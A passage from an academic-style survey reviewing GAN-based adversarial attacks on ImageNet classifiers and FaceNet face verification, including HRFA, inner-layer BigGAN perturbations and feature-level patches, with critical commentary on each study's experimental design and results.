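| Optimisation in $\mathcal{W}^+$ | 4.5 minutes | 0.85 | 11.2° |
| Encoder (e4e) | Under 1 second | 0.75 | 14.6° |
| Tuning the generator | Under 3 minutes | 0.90 | 14.9° |

Tuning gave the best likeness and almost the full effect of the edit, but it must be repeated for each new person. *HyperStyle* (2021) avoids most of that work by training another network to predict the weight changes. It comes close to the quality of optimisation and is nearly as fast as an encoder. *Image Inversion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that interest in GAN inversion has fallen every year as diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, have overtaken GANs.

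Editability matters as much to an attacker as likeness, because a latent search edits the code many times. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, found that optimised codes could fit the photograph so closely that their attack failed, so they used an encoder instead. Tuning fits the generator to a single photograph, which makes the images it produces less certain to look natural.

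An imperfect reproduction can also inflate the measured success of a dodging attack. If it resembles the person less than the photograph does, part of the distance between the embeddings comes from the inversion rather than the search. A fair test would therefore measure how often the verification system fails to match the unaltered reproduction to the person, and attribute only the additional failures to the attack.

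## One attack on object classification and face verification

Song and colleagues searched the latent spaces of generators that made small pictures. *HRFA* (2020) applied the idea to the large public generators. Its High-Resolution Feature-based Attack uses the same kind of latent search for two tasks. With BigGAN it makes 512 by 512 pixel pictures that fool ImageNet classifiers, and with StyleGAN it makes 1024 by 1024 pixel faces that fool a FaceNet model. The team posted a first version under another name in January 2020 and replaced its experiments later that year. The two versions disagree in places, which helps in judging the results.

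The main claim concerns several defences of the time, which filtered fine noise out of each image before the victim model processed it. HRFA alters the shape of a bird or the edges of a face instead of adding noise, so the team expected such filters to fail against it.

### The loss and the two stages

HRFA starts from an image $x_0$ and looks for a latent code $z$ that makes this loss small:

$$L_{HRFA} = \|G(z) - x_0\|_2 + \lambda L_{net}$$

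The first term is the pixel distance between the generated image and the original. Song and colleagues had instead penalised changes to the code. The second term, the net loss, falls as the attacked model gets closer to an error, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

The attack has two stages:

1. Encoding starts from a random code and adjusts it until $G(z)$ is within a set pixel distance of the photograph $x_0$. This is GAN inversion by direct optimisation.
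2. The attack stage continues from that code with the full loss, following the gradient as Song and colleagues did. The stage ends when the net loss falls below a set limit, or after a maximum number of steps.

The encoding stage compares only pixels, although Abdal and colleagues had found that pixel comparison alone did not reproduce photographs well. An attacker who doesn't need a particular photograph can skip this stage and use the image generated from a random code as $x_0$. The team did this for classification and encoded real photographs only for face verification.

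In classification, the net loss is the victim's confidence in the right label $y$:

$$L_{net} = f(y \mid G(z))$$

The attack is untargeted, and no term in the loss measures what the picture shows. Only the pixel distance and BigGAN's class input constrain a picture of a goldfinch to keep showing a goldfinch.

In face verification the attacker wants the distance between two embeddings to grow. The revised paper sets the net loss equal to the face model's output for the two images, and explains that a higher output means more confidence in a match. But FaceNet's output is a distance, so a higher value means less confidence, and minimising it would pull the faces together. This must be a slip in the write-up, because the reported distances did rise. The first version of *HRFA* has a formula that works, where $D$ is the FaceNet distance:

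$$L_{net} = \max(0,\ 1.6 - D(x_0, G(z)))$$

This loss reaches zero once the distance is 1.6. Both versions of the paper use a threshold well below that, so the face search continues long after the match first fails.

The face attack is a form of dodging in which the system compares the altered face with the photograph it was made from. In practice, the system would usually compare it with a different photograph of the same person. Two such photographs are already some distance apart before any alteration, so in this respect the test is harder for the attacker than a real attack would be.

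### Goldfinches and bald eagles

The team made 2,000 adversarial images of goldfinches and bald eagles, two classes that BigGAN generates well, to attack two standard ImageNet classifiers, ResNet152 and a DenseNet. For comparison, the team also attacked these classifiers with PGD and with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest pixel change that causes an error. All three attacks stopped as soon as the classifier mislabeled the image.

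Each adversarial image then went through one of three filters. The mean filter replaces every pixel with the average of its surroundings. Pixel deflection, which Prakash, Moran and colleagues introduced in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), shuffles pixel values locally and then smooths the result. The third filter, proposed in *Feature Distillation* (2018), is a version of JPEG compression redesigned for neural networks. The paper reports over 90% accuracy on adversarial images, with accuracy on ordinary images falling by at most 1%.

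The table gives what the team called the defence evasion rate, the share of filtered images that the victim still labelled wrongly.

| Victim | Attack | Mean filter | Pixel deflection | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | HRFA | 99.56% | 97.47% | 91.67% |
| DenseNet | PGD | 43.61% | 52.88% | 91.70% |
| DenseNet | Carlini-Wagner | 38.45% | 31.54% | 40.31% |
| ResNet152 | HRFA | 100.00% | 99.85% | 99.95% |
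| ResNet152 | PGD | 76.60% | 43.63% | 57.29% |
| ResNet152 | Carlini-Wagner | 71.89% | 24.67% | 23.92% |

HRFA beat PGD by 23 to 56 percentage points in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, on the DenseNet with JPEG, PGD did just as well. It isn't clear which DenseNet this was, because it appears as DenseNet121 in the text and as DenseNet201, a deeper network of the same family, in the table.

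These are error rates after filtering, not plain success rates. Only the first version reports plain success rates, which were over 95% against three classifiers on four classes. In its examples, ResNet152 labelled a goldfinch "quill pen", an eagle "stingray", a spaniel "chain saw" and a steel bridge "lacewing fly". The backgrounds and shapes had changed, but the objects were still recognisable.

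A filter can also cause errors by itself. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) found in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* that JPEG compression slightly lowered a classifier's average confidence even on unaltered photographs. The mean filter in the HRFA experiment seems to do more harm. ResNet152 mislabelled 72% of the Carlini-Wagner images after mean filtering, compared with about 24% after either of the other filters. Perhaps the blur alone was enough to cause many of these errors. If so, HRFA's 100% in the mean-filter column is less impressive than it looks, but the table has no row for unattacked images to check this against.

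The paper also does not mention excluding pictures that the victim mislabelled before the attack began. The attack would stop immediately on such a picture and count as a success.

### How strong the comparison attacks were

Stopping at the first error put the pixel attacks at a disadvantage. PGD moved in steps of 0.003, which is less than one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. It would therefore end just past the decision boundary, where a little smoothing can restore the right label. HRFA also stopped at the first error, but each of its steps regenerates the whole image, so it may have ended further past the boundary. The paper doesn't report the victim model's confidence in its wrong answers, which would settle this.

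Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) had already described the problem in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, smoothing over windows of 2 by 2 pixels cut the success of targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks from nearly 100% to below 6%. They attributed this partly to the attacks' aim of changing the image as little as possible. Dziugaite and colleagues similarly found that JPEG compression worked better against smaller changes when they tested the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. When each pixel value moved by 1 on a scale of 255, compression raised accuracy on ImageNet from 23% to 48%, compared with 58% on clean photographs. With changes of 10, it raised accuracy only from 9% to 17%.

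An attacker who expects a filter can strengthen the attack. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) ran the Carlini-Wagner attack until the wrong label led the others by a chosen margin. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against a detector that compares the classifier's answers on an image before and after applying several filters. The untargeted attack got past the detector 32% of the time at the lowest margin and 96% of the time at a higher one. The pixel changes at the higher margin were about five times as large as at the lowest, though Sharma and Chen still described the distortion as minimal.

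The attacker can also include the filter in the search. Almost two years before HRFA appeared, Athalye and Carlini (2018) used this approach to defeat pixel deflection in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. They ran PGD through the filter, using a differentiable substitute for the shuffling step, which has no usable gradient. This reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0% without changing any pixel value by more than 4 on a scale of 255. Their targeted attacks succeeded 97% of the time. Because the filter is random, they counted a success only if the target label appeared in at least nine runs out of ten.

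PGD's rates of 52.88% and 43.63% after pixel deflection are therefore for an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. HRFA's search also ignored the filters, and knowing about them would probably have raised its rates further. So the experiment is good evidence that these filters don't stop HRFA, but poor evidence that a latent search gets past them better than a well-run pixel attack.

### Two classes and no judges

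Nobody checked that the adversarial birds still looked like goldfinches and eagles to people. This matters because BigGAN often fails to produce the intended class even without an attack. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, asked five people to vote on unaltered BigGAN pictures. In a typical run, the majority judged that about 53 of 192 (28%) did not show the intended class. The rate for goldfinches and eagles is probably lower, since the HRFA team chose those classes for their quality. An attack can only raise the rate, because it keeps changing the picture until a classifier no longer labels it as the intended bird.

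The choice of classes also limits how far the result generalises. According to the first version, the public BigGAN model could generate only four classes. That can't be true of BigGAN in general, because Dunn and colleagues used a pre-trained copy to generate volcanoes, Pomeranians and redshanks. Testing two classes out of a thousand, picked because the generator handles them well, gives the attack its best chance of producing clean pictures. It also reveals little about easily confused classes, where a small change of shape may change the correct label.

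### Three thousand celebrity portraits

For the face experiment, the team drew 3,000 photographs at random from CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity portraits, and encoded each one before attacking it. A distance of 1.1 or more between the altered face and its original counted as a failed match. PGD was the only comparison attack, because the Carlini-Wagner attack needs class labels.

To measure how much each attack changed the portraits, the team used structural similarity (SSIM). It compares two images in small windows, using the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the pixel values in each window and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ between the two:

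$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x, y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fraction stable where the image is dark or flat. Identical images score 1. Random noise lowers the score because it adds variance without adding covariance.

| Attack | SSIM | Mean filter | Pixel deflection | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
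| HRFA | 0.757 | 93.97% | 58.20% | 99.57% |
| PGD | 0.465 | 6.34% | 12.60% | 94.93% |

After the mean filter, HRFA's rate was about 15 times PGD's. After JPEG compression, the two rates were close. Pixel deflection weakened HRFA much more on faces than on birds, leaving an average distance of 1.14, barely above the threshold.

The team took the threshold of 1.1 from a figure caption in the FaceNet paper. According to the caption, 1.1 would correctly classify the few pairs of faces pictured. When Schroff and colleagues tested FaceNet on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark, they arrived at a threshold of 1.242 for nine of the ten parts of the data. The first version of HRFA used that value. At 1.242, the average HRFA face after pixel deflection would count as a match, so the rate of 58.20% would drop, probably to below 50%.

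Neither value comes with a false accept rate for the network under attack. Schroff and colleagues trained their network on at least 100 million face images, while the first HRFA version used a FaceNet model trained on CelebA, the larger collection behind CelebA-HQ. The same distance can correspond to a different false accept rate in a network trained on different data. StyleGAN was trained on CelebA-HQ, so the portraits it had to reproduce were already in its training data. Photographs of people outside that dataset may be harder to encode.

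The paper doesn't report how far apart FaceNet placed the photographs and their encoded copies before the attack stage, but an experiment in the first version is relevant. The code there had 18 × 512 numbers, and the team let the attack change only a share of them, chosen for having the most effect. The average distance was 0.92 with 30% of the numbers free, 1.30 with half and 1.62 with all of them, and a distance above 1.242 breaks the match. The average pixel difference was already 8.1 grey levels at 30% and rose only to 13.0 at 100%, so much of it may have been there before the attack stage started.

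### How the result changed between versions

The first version tested 1,000 faces. It reported average distances, which can be set beside those of the revision.

| Filter | HRFA, first version | PGD, first version | HRFA, revised | PGD, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62 | 1.63 | Not reported | Not reported |
| JPEG | 1.62 | 0.99 | 1.52 | 1.44 |
| Pixel deflection | 1.57 | 0.35 | 1.14 | 0.77 |
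| Random resizing and padding | 1.49 | 0.33 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mean filter | Not tested | Not tested | 1.35 | 0.78 |

JPEG compression stopped PGD in the first version but hardly affected it in the revision. One likely reason is that the revision used a stronger PGD attack, with double the step size and no stated limit on the total pixel change. HRFA's result after pixel deflection instead fell from 1.57 to 1.14, and the revision doesn't explain why.

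The harder run also bears on the claim that HRFA's faces look more like the originals. In the first version, PGD pushed the unfiltered distance to 1.63 with an average change of only 1.3 grey levels, a tenth of HRFA's 13.0. With the usual constant $C_2 = (0.03 \times 255)^2 \approx 58.5$, noise of that size in a completely flat patch of skin gives

$$\mathrm{SSIM} \approx \frac{58.5}{1.3^2 + 58.5} \approx 0.97$$

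The similarity score falls as low as 0.465 only with noise of about eight grey levels, so PGD scored poorly in the revision mostly because the team ran such a strong attack. Without a filter, PGD can fool FaceNet with far smaller changes than HRFA makes.

### What a fairer test would need

The missing error rates, which are the victim's error rates on unattacked images (for faces, the encoded copies) with each filter, would be easy to add. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) included accuracy without an attack in their checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, eleven months before the first version of HRFA. They wrote the checklist for people who test defences, but a claim that an attack is immune to defences needs the same care. They also recommend giving attacks access to the whole defended system, including the filter, and warn against comparisons with methods that others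 have already broken.

The pixel attacks should run until the victim model assigns as much confidence to the wrong class as it does on the HRFA images. One could then compare the attacks at equal visibility, or plot success against the size of the change. For attacks with no fixed limit on distortion, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the distortion instead of a success rate, because such an attack can always change the image more. HRFA penalises distance but sets no limit on it, and the revised paper gives no measure of distortion for the bird images.

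Human judges should decide whether an attacked picture still fits its label. Dunn and colleagues have five people vote on whether the unaltered picture fits its label. Those who say it does then vote on the attacked picture, so the generator's failures don't count for or against the attack. For faces, the judges would have to decide whether two portraits show the same person. Researchers should choose the classes at random.

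Face tests have improved in other ways since 2020. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) attacked seven face recognition models with StyleGAN3 and set the threshold to keep false accepts below a target such as 1%. It compared each altered face with an enrolled image of the same person and capped how far the latent code could move. Its strongest attacker knew both the model and the defence. It also tested models trained on images from a latent search, whereas the HRFA paper tested only filters for pixel noise as defences.

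Shapira and colleagues use filters to test how an attack works. If JPEG compression undoes much of the attack, they conclude that it relied on invisible pixel changes rather than the visible edit. By that test, HRFA's birds fooled the classifiers largely through visible content. The result for faces is less clear. They survived JPEG compression, but after pixel deflection FaceNet matched about 42% of them to their originals, so fine detail may have contributed to the attack.

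## Changing BigGAN's inner layers to fool ImageNet classifiers

HRFA and the searches before it changed only the generator's input, which for BigGAN is a class label and a code of 128 numbers. In 2020, Dunn and colleagues instead changed BigGAN's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. This way, the search can adjust far more numbers, and the attacker can choose how coarse or fine the changes should be.

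BigGAN's early layers mostly determine which objects appear and where, while later layers affect materials, edges and colours. Changing an early layer may therefore alter the shape of a building, and changing a late one may alter the texture of its bricks. In one example from the paper, changes found by searching over all layers made a classifier label a volcano "goldfish". The coarse changes darkened the sky, started an eruption of lava and added a rocky outcrop in the foreground. The fine ones slightly flattened the curve of the volcano and altered the texture of the trees, rocks and cloud.

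### Inner layers compared with the input

An independent comparison suggests that changing BigGAN's inner layers preserves the true class better than changing its input. Riccio and Tonella (*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, 2022) tested Dunn's inner-layer method and a search over BigGAN's input on VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier. Each method produced 20 pictures that were meant to show pizza but that VGG16 labelled as something else, and two people judged each picture. They recognised pizza in all 20 pictures from the inner-layer method. They agreed on only ten of the pictures from the input search, of which six showed a recognisable object and five showed pizza.

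This test was small and covered only one class, and the methods differ in more than the layer they change. The input method altered one number at a time at random, without following a gradient. The inner-layer method also had no advantage on handwritten digits, where 54% of its valid pictures kept their true label, compared with 58% for the input method.

A larger test confirms that searching BigGAN's input often changes the picture's true class. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the most promising input codes. At the larger of two step sizes, the search fooled a VGG19 classifier from all 85 usable starting pictures of teddy bears and all 99 of pizza, but the judges still saw a teddy bear in only 23 of the results and pizza in only 44.

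### How the perturbation works

Dunn and colleagues treat the generator as a chain of layers $G_1, \dots, G_n$, each of which takes the activations $a$ from the layer before. They add a perturbation $p_i$ to the output of each layer and a perturbation $p_0$ to the latent code:

$$G'_i(a) = G_i(a) + \sigma_i \odot p_i$$

$$G'(z; p_0, \dots, p_n) = (G'_n \circ \dots \circ G'_1)(z + p_0)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means that each layer works on the output of the previous one, so an early change passes through all the later layers. If only $p_0$ is nonzero, the attack is an ordinary latent search. If only $p_n$ is nonzero, it is a pixel attack, because the last layer outputs the picture itself.

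The factor $\sigma_i$ contains the standard deviation of each neuron's output in layer $i$, measured over many generated images, and $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. Without this scaling, the same change could be routine for one neuron and extreme for another. For example, adding 0.5 hardly matters for a neuron whose output normally ranges from −1 to 1, but it pushes a neuron that normally stays between −0.1 and 0.1 far outside its usual range.

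The attack is always targeted, with a wrong label $t$ drawn at random. For a generated picture $x$, the search minimises

$$L = \max_j f(x)_j - f(x)_t$$

where $f(x)_j$ is the victim model's confidence in class $j$. The loss reaches zero when $t$ has the highest confidence. Random targets make the test demanding, since confusing one breed of dog with another rarely counts as a success.

Nothing in this loss keeps the picture in its class. Dunn and colleagues relied on the assumption that small changes rarely alter what a picture shows, and asked people to check. They measured size as the Euclidean norm of all the perturbations joined into one long list:

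$$\|p\| = \sqrt{\|p_0\|^2 + \dots + \|p_n\|^2}$$

The search starts with a tight limit on this norm and relaxes it slightly after each step until the victim model outputs $t$. This typically took on the order of 100 steps and a minute on one graphics processor. Relaxing the limit faster finds an error sooner but with a larger norm, so the recorded norms depend partly on how fast the limit was relaxed. They are also hard to picture. For example, a norm of 36 spread evenly over a million activations would move each by less than 4% of its standard deviation.

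### Four classifiers and five judges

The targets were two ordinary classifiers and two adversarially trained ones. The ordinary ones were ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B4, the most accurate ImageNet classifier with public weights at the time. The other two were ResNet50s trained to resist pixel changes. Engstrom and colleagues trained one against PGD with a limit on the $\ell_2$ norm. Wong, Rice and Kolter trained the other, known as "Fast", against the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, with no pixel value changing by more than 4 on a scale of 255. The paper gives the $\ell_2$ limit as 0.3, but a follow-up by the same team gives it as 3. The larger value is more plausible because the $\ell_2$-trained model gets only 35% of images right under attack at that limit.

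The team excluded starting pictures that the five judges rejected or the classifier mislabelled, which left 95 to 161 for each combination of classifier and layer group. When the search could change all 18 layers, it produced the chosen error for over 80% of these pictures with each of the four classifiers. An altered picture counted as a failure if the judges voted that it no longer showed its original class.

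The next table gives the mean size of the perturbations that caused the chosen error. A larger number means a more robust classifier.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, adversarially trained (Engstrom) | 57.9% | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained ("Fast") | 55.5% | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
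| EfficientNet-B4 | 85.2% | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Only numbers in the same column are comparable, since the layer groups contain different activations with different effects on the picture.

The perturbations in the table are larger than necessary. A search over all layers could find the same perturbation as a search over the middle six by leaving the other layers unchanged, so its smallest successful perturbation can never be larger. Yet for three of the four classifiers, the mean size is about 36 for all layers and 22 for the middle six. The search evidently missed smaller solutions when it had more numbers to adjust. The table is therefore better for comparing classifiers under the same search than for measuring the smallest perturbation that fools each one.

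### Robust to pixel changes, weaker against changes of shape

The adversarially trained models are both ResNet50s, so the ordinary ResNet50 is the fairest comparison. Fooling the adversarially trained models took perturbations 14 to 19 times as large in the last six layers, which control fine texture, and about five times as large in the middle layers. In the first six layers, it took smaller perturbations, of sizes 33 and 29, compared with 89 for the ordinary ResNet50 and 97 for EfficientNet-B4. Training against pixel changes had made the classifiers easier to fool by changing shape and layout, with perturbations about a third as large.

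Training on noisy images did harm here, whereas Buzhinsky and colleagues found that it made no real difference to attacks in latent space.

Dunn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training changed which features the classifier uses. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore fine detail, so it relies more on coarse features such as shape, background and overall colour. Some of these merely correlate with the right label in the training photographs, and an attacker who can change them now has more influence over the classifier's answer. In support, Dunn and colleagues cite earlier work by Yin and colleagues, who found that pixel-robust classifiers do worse on pictures with artificial fog.

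The explanation is plausible but untested, since the experiment did not measure which features each classifier relied on. A simpler explanation is that the adversarially trained models may have been less confident about the starting pictures, so a smaller alteration was enough to change their classification. They classify only 55 to 58% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary ResNet50, but the paper doesn't report their confidence on the starting pictures.

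It is also unclear how general the trade-off is, because the evidence comes from two models with the same architecture. On handwritten digits, adversarial training again helped against fine changes but neither helped nor hurt against coarse ones. The team attributes this to the small, simple pictures, in which coarse and fine features differ little. They also ran the method on Progressive GAN, a face generator, and got a facial-attribute classifier to report ten chosen attributes at once, including "bald", "blond hair" and "goatee". No independent judges checked those faces, so they show only that the method runs on another generator.

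### Do the errors carry over?

The follow-up, *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021), tested the trade-off in another way. It changed only the generator's first six layers to attack ordinary classifiers, then ran the resulting images through the two adversarially trained ones. The table gives the share of images that those two models labelled correctly.

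| Ordinary classifier attacked | Attack | Engstrom model | "Fast" model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Pixel changes | 56% | 53% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | BigGAN's first six layers | 27% | 24% |
| ResNet50 | Pixel changes | 36% | 32% |
| ResNet50 | BigGAN's first six layers | 25% | 22% |

The pixel attacks on EfficientNet-B4 hardly transferred to these models, whose accuracy under them (56% and 53%) was close to their accuracy on ordinary photographs. The inner-layer attacks cut that accuracy by about half. Part of the drop may come from pictures that no longer showed their class, which the team estimated at around a fifth from the 2020 votes. But even if all of the Engstrom model's correct answers, 27% of the total, were on the remaining four fifths, its accuracy there would be only 34%. The paper doesn't give the models' accuracy on unaltered BigGAN pictures, so some of the drop could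 also come from the generator itself.

This experiment shows that adversarial training against pixel changes does not remove the errors that the inner-layer search finds. It does not show that the training makes those errors worse, because the pictures were not made to attack the adversarially trained models.

The same paper tested whether the search could expose a known fault. The team retrained classifiers on biased photographs so that each relied on an irrelevant feature. One learned to tell palaces from castles by the sky, which was clear in the palace photographs and cloudy in the castle ones. When the search changed a palace image so that the classifier labelled it a castle, the sky became visibly cloudier in 67% of cases. In the other direction, the sky cleared in 73%.

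Seven other faults gave mixed results. The pictures revealed the fault in 94% and 88% of cases for a classifier that separated alps from volcanoes by colour saturation, but in only 15% and 16% for one that separated mugs from cups by the side the handle was on. The team judged the pictures themselves, which they acknowledged was partly subjective. They suspected that some classifiers had learned a different shortcut from the one intended, and that BigGAN could not easily produce some of the changes. For example, it rarely generates lemons surrounded by leaves.

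### Features that work in any picture

The perturbations so far each belong to one picture. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used BigGAN's inner layers to make features that fool a classifier in many pictures. They tried three main forms, with a ResNet50 as the usual victim:

- A patch is a small generated square pasted into a photograph, where it covers a sixteenth of the area.
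- A region attack replaces the activations at one place in an inner layer, and the remaining layers blend the change into the generated picture.
- A generalized patch is the part of the picture that a region attack altered most, cut out along its own outline and pasted into other pictures.

Patches generally worked best. To make them reusable, the team optimised the perturbation $\delta$ for its average effect:

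$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{x, t, l}\left[L(f(A(x, \delta, t, l)), y_{target}) + L_{reg}\right]$$

Here $A$ produces the attacked image from a source image $x$, a random transformation $t$, such as a rotation or blur, and an insertion point $l$. The loss $L$ falls as the victim classifier's confidence in the target class rises. The search controls only $\delta$, so it has to find a feature that works for any source image, transformation and insertion point.

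The term $L_{reg}$ discourages fine noise and can also disguise the feature. Without a disguise, a search for "fly" might produce a picture of a fly, which the classifier would be right to label "fly". The disguise terms reward features that BigGAN's discriminator rates as realistic and that a second classifier confidently assigns to a class other than the target. The disguises were imperfect, however. One patch for the target "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane, but its colours and patterning resembled a pufferfish's, and these may have dominated once the patch was small.

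A control experiment shows that the patches do more than depict the target class. When the team pasted resized photographs of that class into other pictures, the classifier's mean confidence in it was only 0.24%.

Casper and colleagues then made 100 disguised patches, printed the ten that had worked best on screen, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The classifier had labelled all nine objects correctly without a patch. With a patch present, its mean confidence in the target class was 31.2%, more than half the on-screen mean for the same patches. Confidence varied greatly between photographs, with a standard deviation of 31.8 percentage points. These figures cover only the best tenth of the patches, and they don't show how often the classifier was fooled.

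The features could also transfer to other classifiers. The team optimised 64 patches and generalized patches of each form against an ensemble of seven classifiers, then tested them on a ResNet50 outside the ensemble. Many failed, but a sizable fraction achieved a mean confidence above 10%. Attacking several models at once probably helped, because the features could not rely on a quirk of just one.

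### What the features reveal about a classifier

A feature that reliably produces the label "fly" is a clue to what the classifier associates with flies, but it may work because of hidden patterns rather than what people see in it. Casper and colleagues tested their interpretations of such features with copy/paste attacks, which replace the generated feature with a photograph of a similar natural object.

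Patches that made ResNet50 classify bees as flies contained brightly coloured circles, so the team pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. ResNet50 had classified the original photograph as a bee with 55% confidence, but it classified the altered one as a fly with 97% confidence. Other patches suggested that adding blue objects could make it classify Indian elephants as African ones, and this worked too. The method also found associations without any pasting. Barber-pole stripes raised the score for "barbershop", which is reasonable, but a certain kind of skin raised the score for "bikini", which the team called a socially harmful bias.

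The copy/paste tests are best read as demonstrations, and the team called the evaluation a proof of concept. For most pairs of classes, they tried up to ten natural objects and showed the six photographs, out of 50, in which the chosen object most raised the classifier's confidence in the target class. Still, the traffic light is stronger evidence than a plausible-looking patch, because it tested a prediction that could have failed, using an ordinary object.

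Casper and colleagues also trained classifiers on attacked pictures from five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers. Accuracy at telling the two classes apart rose by 42 percentage points on average, and by 60 for patches. This gain shows that the classifiers learned to handle such pictures, but the paper does not describe a new attack on the retrained classifiers, so it is unclear whether they would withstand another search.

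### Retraining the generator

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) had already explored that second question on digits, changing the generator's weights and leaving the latent code alone. Like AT-GAN, their method trains the generator instead of searching for each picture separately. But while AT-GAN ties each picture to the original generator's output, Dunn and colleagues kept the ordinary GAN training, which rewards realistic pictures, and added a reward for fooling the classifier under attack.

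The rewards for attack strength and realism conflict. When the team trained a generator from scratch, the two rewards' gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions, so strengthening the attack made the images less realistic. Starting from a trained generator reduced the conflict. The team also applied the attack reward in only a random share of the training steps, so that the other steps could restore realism.

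People saw the intended digit in 80% of the images that Kolter and Wong's certified digit classifier misclassified. In a separate experiment, the team repeatedly retrained a generator to fool a classifier, then trained the classifier on the resulting images until it got nearly all of them right. Each round started again from the original generator. After 30 rounds, retraining the generator could still raise the share of images that fooled the classifier to over 80%. The same kind of classifier training quickly stopped Song and colleagues' latent search, which keeps the generator fixed.

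When BigGAN was retrained to fool ResNet152 on ImageNet, over 99% of its pictures received a wrong label within 40 training steps. Training BigGAN from scratch takes about 100,000 steps. Targeted attacks were much harder, typically taking about 100 steps before more than 10% of the pictures received the chosen label.

The 99% figure is weaker evidence than the 80% from the 2020 paper, because it counts how often ResNet152 disagreed with the class given to BigGAN, and nobody checked whether the pictures still showed that class. Their Inception Score, an automatic measure of how recognisable and varied they are, also typically dropped from 70 to 12. Some of that drop may have occurred because the attack also fooled the classifier used to compute the score. But without human judges, there is no way to tell how many of the errors were ResNet152's and how many were BigGAN's. Changing activations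 avoids much of this problem, because it leaves the weights as they were and the search can stop at a small change.

### Starting from the wrong answer

Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, also perturbed activations but reversed the search. They used BigBiGAN, a relative of BigGAN with an encoder that turns photographs into codes. They split its generator into an early part $D_1$ and a late part $D_2$, and looked for the perturbation that solves

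$$\min_p \; \|D_2(D_1(z_0) + p) - x_0\|_2 \quad \text{such that } f \text{ gives the target label}$$

where $x_0$ is the original picture and $z_0$ its code. The search starts from a picture that already has the target label, such as broccoli, and moves towards the original, for example a dog. Whenever a step would lose the label, the method pulls it back. Every picture along the way is therefore "broccoli" to the classifier, an EfficientNet-B0, and traces of the vegetable remain in the colour and texture of the dog's fur.

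The method always ends with the classifier making an error, so a success rate would be meaningless. It should be judged by how close the final picture is to the original and whether the picture still shows a dog. For ImageNet, the paper gives only examples and no human votes. The examples were made from hand-picked animal photographs, with broccoli as the only target.

The examples show how the choice of layer affects the image. Perturbing the first inner layer turned a bird entirely black and made its background uniform. Perturbing the second altered recognisable features, such as the length of a beak, and perturbing the third produced something close to pixel noise. Čermák and Adam chose the second layer as a compromise. Dunn and colleagues found that a classifier that resists changes at one depth can be weak at another, which is a further reason to test several.

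### Newer classifiers

No one appears to have published a rerun of these inner-layer attacks on image classifiers from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent papers address different questions. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) adds random noise to a generator's latent code and turns concepts inside the generator on or off, then measures whether a ResNet and two more interpretable classifiers change their answers. Random noise is a much weaker test than a search for changes that fool the classifier. Also, for part of the comparison, the reference label is the answer two classifiers agreed on rather than a human label. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) makes adversarial examples through the latent space of a generative model.

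Some researchers instead test classifiers for faults with StyleGAN, whose style vectors also act at its inner layers. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) finds the style dimensions that most affect a digit classifier's performance and adjusts them until the classifier fails. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) uses StyleGAN to find pictures that leave a classifier undecided between two chosen classes.

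So far, the evidence for a trade-off between robustness to pixel changes and robustness to shape changes comes from two adversarially trained ResNet50s from 2019 and 2020. Both lost considerable accuracy on ordinary images during training. Repeating the test on adversarially trained models that are as accurate as their normally trained counterparts would show whether the weakness to shape changes comes from adversarial training itself or from the loss of accuracy.

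## StyleGAN attacks that use the face recognition model's gradients

A face recognition model outputs an embedding instead of a label, so an attack on face verification has to change the distance between embeddings. An attacker who has the model's gradients can use the chain rule to compute the gradient of that distance with respect to StyleGAN's latent code, as with a classifier's loss. Most studies of such attacks date from 2018 to 2024. They used StyleGAN mainly to make attacks that transfer to hidden models, or to change a face without changing whose face it is.

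### Losses for dodging and impersonation

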